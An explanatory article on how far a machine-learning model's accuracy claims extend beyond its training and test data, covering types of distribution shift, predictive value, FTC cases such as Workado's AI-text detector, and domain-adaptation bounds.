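# When a Model's Training Distribution Differs from Its Advertised Domain of Use

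## Training data, tested data and advertised use

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input (an X-ray, a recording, an essay) with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers. A model's training distribution is the range and mix of data it learned from. Buyers then run the model on other data, often from places and people that contributed no training data, and sellers often describe it as good for all of them. How far beyond its training and test data can a developer truthfully claim that a model works?

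Take an imagined case. A company builds a model that reads chest X-rays and flags pneumonia. Its training images come from two large city hospitals. The company sets aside some images from the same two hospitals, finds that the model gets 98% of them right, and sells it to hospitals everywhere as "98% accurate". (The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, concerned an advertised figure of exactly that size.)

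### Four things behind one number

The company's phrase conflates four things. The training distribution here is two hospitals, with their scanners, patients and radiologists' labelling habits, over a certain period. The tested domain consists of the kinds of input on which someone has measured the model's performance. Here that is the same two hospitals, but the company could have tested at a third, or tested only adults after training on all ages. The domain of use consists of the inputs, people, equipment and settings of actual practice, which might include a rural clinic with a portable machine. The advertised domain is the domain of use that the seller says the model is good for, which here is all hospitals.

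Whether the claim is honest depends mostly on how closely the tested domain matches the advertised one, and less directly on the training data. A model trained on data from two hospitals that passed tests at two hundred has good evidence behind it, much more than a model trained on data from two hundred hospitals that passed a test at two.

The EU's AI Act makes similar distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as the data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and testing data as the data used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies, including in "promotional or sales materials and statements", and its "performance" is its ability to achieve that purpose. So a company that writes "for all hospitals" in its sales material widens the purpose by which the Act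 defines the system's performance.

### What an internal test measures

The 98% comes from an internal test. Developers shuffle the images they have collected, train on most of them, and hold back the rest until training is over. (Machine-learning papers use "validation set" for another portion of the images, which developers use during training, while medical papers use "validation" for the test itself.) Testing on the held-back images is a useful check for overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training images and does badly even on new patients at the same hospital.

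Accuracy on the held-back images estimates the chance that the model is right on one more image from the same mix of images and right answers at the two hospitals. With 5,000 independent images and a score of 98%, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 5,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate is a good one. Ten times as many images would reduce the error to about 0.06 points, but the company would still be estimating accuracy on that same mix. A third hospital has a different mix, so the model's accuracy there is a different quantity, which no number of images from the first two hospitals estimates directly.

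The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme thought experiment in which a model that tells cats from dogs is used in a place where the pictures are the same but the two labels are swapped. A model that was right 98% of the time would now be right 2% of the time, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Hospitals don't swap "pneumonia" and "healthy", but ruling out such a swap requires an assumption about how the two places relate, which the internal test does not supply. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a score on held-back development data is usually assumed to represent performance in clinics, and that this assumption often fails.

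The same textbook chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Any held-back portion of those samples would also have contained students, so an internal test would have given excellent results.

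External validation means testing a model on data from a source that supplied no training data, such as another hospital. Medical authors often also count later patients from the original hospital. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues write that internal validation addresses reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation addresses whether performance carries over to other settings. They add that a single external study is only a snapshot of one place and time. A good result at a new hospital is direct evidence about that hospital. It also makes success at another hospital more plausible, depending on how closely that one resembles the hospitals used for training and testing. A 2026 review, *Radiomics in spinal research*, treats models with only internal results as a source of hypotheses that are not yet ready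 for the clinic.

Tests of language models have a similar problem. They usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). Evaluators often publish one figure without deciding which they mean. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the result depends partly on which questions happened to be chosen. It also covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and customers' questions may not be much like them.

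### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use. Data from the same source and mix as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different one are out-of-distribution. To sort the differences, it helps to split the mix of pairs in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is the right one, and the bar means "given". For example, P(Y | X) is the chance of pneumonia given a particular image.

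Sometimes only the inputs change. The rural clinic's portable machine produces blurrier images, or the clinic's patients are older, but an image with a given appearance still has the same chance of showing pneumonia. Statisticians call this covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. Inputs can also change in speech recognition. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists several ways in which speech varies, such as vocabulary size, whether people are talking to a machine or to each other, the microphone and background noise, and the speaker's accent or age.

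The frequency of the classes can also change. For example, one in five patients X-rayed in a city emergency department might have pneumonia, compared with one in fifty at a screening clinic, while the disease looks the same in both places. P(Y) then changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. This is called label shift, prior probability shift or, in medicine, prevalence shift. Such differences are common. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues give the example of a study of women with ovarian tumours, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres.

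The third possibility is concept shift, where the relation between input and answer changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a chest X-ray example in which certain hazy patches once labelled "bacterial pneumonia" might, after 2020, be labelled "COVID-19 pneumonia". Castro and colleagues point to hospitals with slightly different labelling policies, or with trainees doing the labelling in one place and senior radiologists in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that changing a cut-off has the same effect. If doctors raise the threshold at which a measurement counts as "positive", some old positives become negatives.

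When the class frequency changes, P(Y | X) changes too, because an ambiguous shadow is less likely to be pneumonia in a place where pneumonia is rare. This is still label shift as long as the appearance of each class stays the same. Under concept shift, the link between appearance and answer changes in a way that adjusting for class frequency cannot correct.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the different kinds of shift occur together more often than not. For example, new rules on which patients to include can change the inputs, the class frequencies and the relation between inputs and answers at once. The same work warns against treating similar-looking datasets as proof that no shift has occurred, which limits how much a seller can infer from a table showing that patients' ages are similar.

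### The usual scores

Most classifiers output a number for each case, and someone picks a threshold above which the case counts as positive. Accuracy is the share of all cases the model then classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases it classifies as positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases it classifies as negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the model flags more of both the positive and the negative cases.

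AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, and the patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

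AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. If every probability from the model were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. A model can therefore keep a good AUROC at a new hospital where its old threshold is useless.

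Speech recognition needs a different measure, since a transcript isn't simply right or wrong. The word error rate compares the transcript with a correct one and counts the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words spoken

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance transcribed with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a word error rate of 10/13, or 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. It also gives every word equal weight. If a doctor dictates "the patient has no fever" and the transcript reads "the patient has a fever", the word error rate is only 20%.

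### The same model in two places

A change in class frequency alone can make a useful model produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the X-ray model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and is used on 10,000 patients in the emergency department, where 20% have pneumonia, and 10,000 in the screening clinic, where 2% do.

| | Emergency department (20%) | Screening clinic (2%) |
|---|---|---|
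| Patients with pneumonia | 2,000 | 200 |
| Patients without it | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 180 |
| False flags | 800 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 80% | 98% |

The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

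positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

In the emergency department, the share of flagged patients who are sick is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. In the clinic it is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 16%. The model has the same sensitivity, specificity and accuracy in both places, but a doctor at the clinic who acts on a flag will be wrong about five times in six. False flags come from healthy patients, and the clinic has far more healthy patients for each sick one.

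An accuracy figure is of very little use to a buyer without the class frequency. The last row of the table shows that, at the clinic, a program that answers "no" to every image is 98% accurate but never finds a case. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes three sets of test cases in which 27 of 103, 36 of 78 and 447 of 449 masses were malignant. On the third set, a program that always answered "malignant" would be more than 99% accurate.

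The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% in both places, which is generous. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* notes that this holds only if disease status alone affects the test's outcome. A screening clinic would probably see earlier and milder pneumonia, which is harder to spot, so its real figure could well be worse than 16%.

### From a score to a claim

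The company's 98% may be genuine, but it doesn't by itself show that the model works in all hospitals. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, compares this kind of inference to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue if first examined after it. The observations can't be used to tell which is true. Similarly, the internal test result fits a model that can read chest X-rays in general and one that can read only those from these two hospitals, and testing on more images from the same hospitals won't distinguish between them.

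More studies don't automatically help. Reynolds argues that two sound studies can fail to support a joint conclusion because they use the same word for different things. Suppose one study measures the X-ray model on its own at the two original hospitals, and another measures radiologists working with a later version at a third. Both are about "the model", but together they don't show that the later version works unaided anywhere. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes asking which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and on which assumptions, instead of what score a system achieved.

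Several kinds of evidence help show how broad such a claim can be and still be true. Theory identifies the assumptions under which performance carries over to new data. Benchmark experiments deliberately change the data and measure how the score changes. Some of these experiments test the effect of shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Tests closer to commercial use include transfer tests of AI-content detectors, external validation in medical imaging, and tests of speech recognisers on speakers and rooms unlike those in the standard test sets. Surveys of evaluation reports and model cards (short public documents on a model's purpose, training and testing) show how much of this a buyer could find out. Legal cases concern substantiation, the evidence a seller must already have when making a claim.

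## Legal cases over accuracy claims

In the United States, a company must have evidence for an accuracy figure before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this rule. Its case against Workado is an unusually clear example of a seller whose accuracy figure came from a different kind of data than its customers had.

### What Workado sold

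Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sells tools for producing marketing copy. One of them, the AI Content Detector, classifies text as written by a person or a machine. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado offered limited free use from at least November 2022, and also sold unlimited use for $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024. The detector coloured each sentence of a customer's text red, orange or green. Red meant the sentence read as "very robotic", and orange came with advice to change the structure and wording. The customers were mainly advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. A marketer could use the colours to find and rewrite sentences that made copy read as AI-written.

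Workado advertised on its website that its detector could tell human text from AI text with 98.3% accuracy, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) "and more". It described the training material as blog posts, essays, Wikipedia entries and articles, with content from several language models. It also advertised that the detector would flag human writing as AI if it sounded robotic, even though every such flag is an error that lowers the detector's accuracy.

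According to the FTC, Workado took the model behind its product from Hugging Face, a public website where people share AI models, and did not train or adjust it. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

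The students were open about what the model was for. They put "academic" in its name, and its Hugging Face page, *roberta-academic-detector* (andreas122001, 2023), gave its language as English and listed a collection of research abstracts among its datasets. A buyer of Workado's product would have had no reason to look there, but Workado must have visited that page, or one like it, to get the model.

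The edit history of that page begins on 7 May 2023, about six months after the earliest date the FTC gives for Workado's detector and its claims, so either the detector ran on something else at first or the complaint's dates are imprecise. The complaint's screenshots are from October 2023 and April 2024, when the model was certainly available.

### The students' own results

The students published results from three tests on data kept out of training: one on academic writing, one on other kinds of writing, and one that combined them. The tests covered a wider domain than the training data, so a buyer could see how far performance fell outside academic writing. On non-academic text, a mix of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC alleges that Workado relied only on the academic result.

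Those two figures also say something about the human-written texts, given a couple of assumptions. If a share p of the test texts came from AI, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Suppose that half of the texts were AI-written and that both figures come from the same run. Then 0.745 = 0.5 × 0.532 + 0.5 × specificity, which makes the specificity 95.8%. For a test of 1,000 texts, the results would look like this:

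| | AI-written texts | Human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 266 | 21 |
| Passed as human | 234 | 479 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

On this reading, nearly all of the errors are AI texts that the detector missed. Of the texts it flagged, 93% would be AI-written, but only 67% of the texts it passed would be human-written. The unreliable passes are a problem for Workado's typical customer, a marketer who wants to know whether AI copy will go unnoticed and is reassured by a row of green sentences.

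If a professor checked 1,000 essays and one in ten came from AI, the detector would flag about 53 of the 100 AI essays and 38 of the 900 human-written ones, so more than four in ten accusations would be false.

Neither assumption is certain. The FTC calls 74.5% the developers' "best result", which suggests several runs, and the complaint does not give the share of AI-written texts in the non-academic test. If the 53.2% comes from a different balanced run, accuracy in that run was at most 74.5%, so its specificity was at most 95.8% and perhaps much lower. If both figures come from one run in which only 30% of the texts were AI-written, the specificity would be 84%.

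The students' figures for research abstracts do fit the balanced reading, though. On abstracts, the model was 98.2% accurate and detected 99.7% of the AI text, which implies a specificity of 96.7% if the test was balanced. Its sensitivity would then have fallen by almost half on other kinds of writing, and its specificity by about one percentage point. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to recognise ChatGPT abstracts and labels most other text as human.

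All of this concerns the type of text. Workado also advertised the detector for text from other AI systems, but the complaint contains no test results for that claim. The 74.5% figure is better evidence than the 98.3% of the accuracy Workado's customers could expect, but it comes from somebody else's test set, and "non-academic text" is not the same as marketing copy.

### Fifty-three per cent of what?

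When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said "independent testing" had found an accuracy rate of just 53% on general-purpose content. That doesn't match the complaint, where 53.2% is the model's sensitivity and its accuracy on the mix of human and AI texts is as high as 74.5%.

The students' tests were independent of Workado, since the students had no stake in its sales, but they were testing their own model.

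Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the same announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts, and the detector probably flagged far fewer. In the complaint, the FTC applied the comparison more narrowly, to a customer who only wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected. For that customer, only sensitivity matters, and 53.2% is close to a coin toss. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the official notice inviting public comments, also reports the 53% figure for AI-generated non-academic text.

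The press release was meant to correct an overly broad accuracy claim, but it contained another one. It omitted the complaint's qualifier "AI-generated" and so presented sensitivity as accuracy. The error made no difference to the case, since 74.5% is still far below 98.3%.

### What a seller has to hold

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, which includes requiring advertisers to substantiate factual claims. In a policy statement attached to its decision against the drug company Thompson Medical, the FTC (1984) explained how it applies this requirement.

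The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends first on the advertisement. If it says "tests prove", the FTC expects the advertiser to have at least those tests. If it only implies a certain kind of support, the advertiser needs whatever support buyers would take it to mean. If it mentions no particular level of support, the FTC assumes that consumers expect a "reasonable basis". What counts as reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would think sensible.

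Most readers presumably assume that a figure like 98.3% was measured, and Workado's was, but the measurement did not match the company's claim. The students' academic result could have supported an advertisement that read "98% accurate on research abstracts, tested against ChatGPT", though that would have persuaded very few marketers to subscribe.

The substantiation requirement also changes what the FTC has to prove. The single charge against Workado is that its 98% claim was untrue, misleading or unsupported by evidence when the company made it. The FTC therefore didn't need to establish the detector's real accuracy on marketing copy, only that Workado lacked good evidence for its claim. A seller could in principle break the rule with a claim that later turned out to be correct, if it didn't have that evidence when it made the claim.

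It makes sense to put this burden on the company that chooses the accuracy figure. Customers can't easily check the figure, because that takes a large collection of texts whose authorship is already known. The company is in a much better position to run the test or make a weaker claim.

### The order

Workado settled with the FTC under a final *Decision and Order* dated 21 August 2025. The company neither admits nor denies the allegations, except for the facts that give the FTC jurisdiction. It pays no fine or refunds, but accepts conditions on its future claims about any product that detects AI-generated or AI-altered text or images.

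Workado may make such a claim only if it is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. This means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must be good enough, plentiful enough and recent enough, and Workado must consider it alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence. That last condition would make it hard for Workado to advertise the academic result and leave out the non-academic one.

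The condition applies each time Workado repeats a claim, but the company can rely on an old test for as long as it remains adequate, and it has no duty to update anything if it stops making claims. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* therefore overstates the condition when it says that the company must retest its software with every claim and update it to keep pace with new AI models. Still, new language models come out every few months, and it is hard to see how a test on ChatGPT text from 2023 could support a claim about the chatbots of 2026.

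The record-keeping terms come closest to addressing the mismatch between training data and use, because the FTC wants to be able to inspect the argument for applying results from the tested domain to the domain of use. Workado must keep its test data and documents on their sources, the number of examples in each class, any steps it took to prevent overlap between the training and test data, and any differences in how it processed the two. It must also keep any documents on why it considers the test data suitable for the "expected use cases", including why their distribution is appropriate.

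As worded, this requires Workado to preserve such an argument but not to write one. The main condition gives it a reason to write one, because a test on the wrong data would not count as sufficient evidence. For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any test or complaint that calls the claim into question.

Workado had to email its subscribers a letter, drafted by the FTC, telling them that the FTC says the company had no proof for its 98% claim and that the company has stopped making it. The order lasts at least 20 years, and a violation can cost up to $53,088, as the FTC noted when it announced the settlement.

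The FTC's notice inviting comments also described a provision that would require Workado to post a statement of its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), nor the final order contains this provision. Both still cross-reference a provision on a "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", and the reference looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. The omission matters to buyers because the order lets the FTC demand to see Workado's evidence but gives no such right to customers deciding whether to pay for the detector.

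### Two comments and two refusals

Two organisations commented on the proposed order, and both asked for a stronger one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its algorithms to independent testing. EPIC (2025) argued that average consumers cannot test such claims and that companies cannot be trusted to check their own products. It also wanted the FTC to call the conduct unfair as well as deceptive, on the grounds that customers had paid for a service that couldn't do what the company promised. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for third-party testing, and wanted Workado to publish its detectors' efficacy on its website, tell customers they could cancel, and report on how it handled the data they submitted.

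The FTC rejected all these requests and voted to finalise the order unchanged. It replied that independent testing can form part of a company's evidence, but that the ban on unsupported claims already addressed the conduct in the complaint.

Independent testing would have helped less than the commenters suggest, at least if it meant only a test by outsiders, because people with no connection to Workado had already tested the model and published a result that contradicted the company's advertisement. Customers needed either a test on the kind of text they submitted or a seller willing to quote the right result. A requirement to publish the evidence would probably have helped them more, since a reader who saw "tested on research abstracts" next to "98.3%" could have realized that the figure might not apply to other kinds of text.

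EPIC's letter also lists other AI products that fell short of their advertised performance, including a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. EPIC writes that the seller put the system's accuracy at 76–83%, and that a later study of 27,000 patients found an accuracy of 63% and many missed cases. These figures are actually AUROCs of 0.76–0.83 and 0.63, which EPIC confused with accuracy. The gap is still serious, but an AUROC of 0.63 does not mean that the system was right about 63% of patients.

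### Faces and weapons

IntelliVision, a San Jose company, sold facial recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had zero gender or racial bias, and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC's complaint alleged that the company had no tests to support its accuracy and bias claims. The training images showed about 100,000 different people, and IntelliVision had used software to create variants of those images. Variants can make a model less sensitive to lighting or angle, but they add no new people, and a buyer would take "millions of faces" to mean millions of people.

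IntelliVision's comparison of its software with other products was easy to refute. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the software was not among the top hundred algorithms tested by NIST. For the claim of zero bias, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence. It could hardly go further and say how biased the software was, because nobody had produced the relevant measurements.

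The company also claimed that photos and videos could not fool its software. The FTC found that its tests were too weak to support such an unqualified claim and did not include a comparison of demographic groups. Such claims are especially hard to support because many failed attempts to fool a system are good evidence that those methods don't work on it, but weaker evidence about untested methods.

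The settlement resembles Workado's. Under an order of 8 January 2025, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent evidence, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* explains. In his statement, Ferguson treats the "millions" of faces as part of the first count against IntelliVision, whereas the only count against Workado concerns the 98% figure, even though Workado's description of its training data was at least as inaccurate. The FTC can therefore include a false account of training data in a charge, but it doesn't always do so.

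Evolv sells AI-based security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It advertised that they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, so that people could walk through without emptying their bags. In a case brought in November 2024, the FTC alleged that scanners in schools had missed weapons and had also stopped students for ordinary belongings. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Raising a scanner's sensitivity catches more knives but also produces more false alarms from laptops and binders, which are common in schools. Evolv settled too, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some of its school customers cancel their contracts.

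### Legal research tools

The best evidence on AI tools that answer lawyers' questions comes from academics rather than a regulator. Many of these tools search a database of cases and statutes, then have a language model write an answer from the results. Sellers presented this as a cure for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. LexisNexis, one of the two big companies in the market, advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations.

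Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it cited a source that did not support its claims. By that measure, the tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so the search helped, but they still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

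LexisNexis could point out that the advertised phrase was about linked citations. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it, so the slogan might be literally true even when the answers are wrong. Under the FTC's policy, that defence would depend on what buyers took the phrase to mean, and a busy lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" might well expect more than working links.

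The researchers wanted to find out where the tools break, so some of their questions contained false premises or asked about recent changes in the law. The 17–33% range therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary queries go wrong, and the products have changed since the tests, which date from 2024. The results are still strong evidence against a claimed rate of zero, which a few clear failures would be enough to disprove.

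### What a settlement settles

The account of Workado's conduct comes from the FTC, which issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof. Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv all settled, so no judge weighed the evidence, no expert faced cross-examination, and the companies never had to present their side.

Anyone can check parts of the FTC's account by comparing the model and test results the students published with the screenshots of Workado's advertisements in the complaint. The allegation that Workado did no testing of its own is harder for an outsider to check, though a company with good test results would be unlikely to settle on these terms.

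A consent order binds the company that signed it, and its wording is negotiated, but lawyers also read it as a sign of what the FTC will look for from other sellers. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises clients that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, but will probably require information about both training and testing.

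The FTC has at least continued to act on such claims after a change of leadership. Ferguson, who supported the IntelliVision case as a commissioner, was chairman by the time of the Workado case, and the FTC approved the final Workado order by three votes to none. Workado's first sworn compliance report was due in August 2026, and three more are due at yearly intervals after that. The order runs until at least August 2045.

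These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the FTC picks few targets and tends to pick clear ones. Workado's mismatch was very clear, because the model had "academic" in its name and the model's developers had already published the disappointing result. Most sellers will have evidence that fits their claims better than Workado's did, but still not exactly. The Workado order requires test data appropriate for the expected use, but it doesn't specify how similar the test data and the actual use must be for an accuracy figure to apply.

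## What theory can guarantee outside the training distribution

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what one can infer from examples, shows how far a model's accuracy on untested inputs could fall below its test result, given an assumption about those inputs. Without any assumption, that accuracy could be very low.

### Assuming nothing

Take the X-ray model again, which is right on 98% of images like those from its two original hospitals. Suppose 60% of the images it meets in use are of that kind and 40% are not. If u is its unknown accuracy on the 40%, then

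overall accuracy = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × u = 0.588 + 0.4u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, overall accuracy can range from 58.8% to 98.8%. The width of this range equals the share of inputs outside the tested domain, so testing more images from the original hospitals would not narrow it.

Even this calculation assumes that the 60% have the same mix as the test images, and that somebody knows the 60/40 split. Workado's customers rarely submitted research abstracts, so the academic test alone was consistent with any figure from almost 0% to almost 100%.

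According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used this kind of worst-case calculation in 1953 for surveys in which some people didn't answer, but gave it up because the results were often so conservative. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to causal questions. The model's overall accuracy is "partially identified" here, meaning that the data are compatible with more than one value of it.

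Each further assumption about the untested 40% narrows the range:

| Assumption about accuracy on the untested 40% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% to 98.8% |
| No higher than on tested inputs | 58.8% to 98.0% |
| No higher, and at least 50% | 78.8% to 98.0% |
| No higher, and at most 10 points lower | 94.0% to 98.0% |
| The same | 98.0% |

A company that advertises "98% accurate" for all hospitals relies on the assumption in the last row. To promise 90% instead, it would still have to assume that the model gets at least (0.9 − 0.588) / 0.4 = 78% of the images outside the tested domain right. To promise 90% without assuming anything about those images, it would have to make sure that they were no more than about 8% of customers' images.

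Stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions, but people have less reason to believe those conclusions. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. Sellers have an incentive to choose the more powerful conclusion.

### One set of data, two accuracies

Labels are expensive because someone has to establish the right answer for each image. But a clinic could easily provide a few thousand X-rays without diagnoses, and it would be convenient if the company could work out the model's accuracy from those.

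In general, theory cannot guarantee a model's accuracy outside the training distribution. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with complete knowledge of the original distribution, labels included, and of the new inputs without labels, one can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift uniquely determines P(Y | X) there. Estimating the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new distribution.

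For example, suppose that half the patients at the original hospitals have pneumonia. A shadow appears on 90% of the images from sick patients and 30% of those from healthy ones. The model flags every image with a shadow as pneumonia, so it is right 80% of the time. At the clinic, 36% of the images have a shadow, and nobody knows the diagnoses.

Perhaps this is covariate shift, where patients with the same image are equally likely to be sick in both places. At the original hospitals, 75% of patients with a shadow were sick and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. If so, the accuracy at the clinic is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

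It may instead be label shift, where the clinic has fewer sick patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, shadows appear on 36% of images, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Accuracy at the clinic is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.

The same data are therefore consistent with accuracy rising by three points or falling by eight. Garg and colleagues make the same argument with bell curves and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A doctor at the clinic might know which explanation is more plausible, but that knowledge doesn't come from the images. If neither explanation holds, the accuracy could be anything.

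### The Ben-David bound

The best-known guarantee for new data comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the place that supplied the labelled data the source and the new place the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Source error is the share of cases the model gets wrong in the original setting, 2% for the X-ray model.

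The divergence measures how well a given kind of classifier, such as all linear classifiers, can distinguish source images from target images. Any two classifiers of that kind disagree with each other on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of classifiers. Calculating it doesn't require the correct diagnoses, because it depends only on the classifiers' answers.

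The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one of that kind with the lowest sum of source error and target error. A small λ means that a single classifier works well on both the source and the target.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The model's target error is at most the best joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the model and that classifier disagree on target images. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source images plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on source images is at most the sum of their source errors, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

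Suppose the largest gap in disagreement is 10 points, and the best joint classifier has an error of 1% at the original hospitals and 3% at the clinic. A model with 98% accuracy at the original hospitals then has an error of at most 2% + 10% + 4% = 16% at the clinic. Its accuracy there is guaranteed to be at least 84% and may well be higher.

The thought experiment with swapped cat and dog labels shows why the bound needs λ. The source and target pictures are the same, so the divergence is zero. But any classifier that is wrong on a share e of the source pictures is wrong on 1 − e of the target pictures, so λ is 100%. The bound is then 102%, which guarantees nothing. This is appropriate because the model's real error on the target pictures is 98%.

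To calculate λ, the company would need diagnoses from the clinic, because λ depends on how often the best joint classifier is wrong there. With enough of those diagnoses, it could test its own model directly. The bound is therefore least useful to a seller who has no labels from the new setting and so most needs a guarantee.

In their experiments, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible. They trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, using books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as sources and clothing as the target. The assumption is reasonable because words like "great" are positive whatever the product, but it is a judgement about language, not a measurement.

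The divergence is also hard to calculate. The researchers estimated it by training a linear classifier to tell the two sets of reviews apart, which may underestimate it. A guarantee needs a figure that is certain not to be too low, and finding one is computationally intractable for linear classifiers. For books and DVDs, even this estimate was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss on a two-way task, so the bound guaranteed nothing for those products. The estimates still ranked the product types usefully, since classifiers trained on products estimated to be further from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews.

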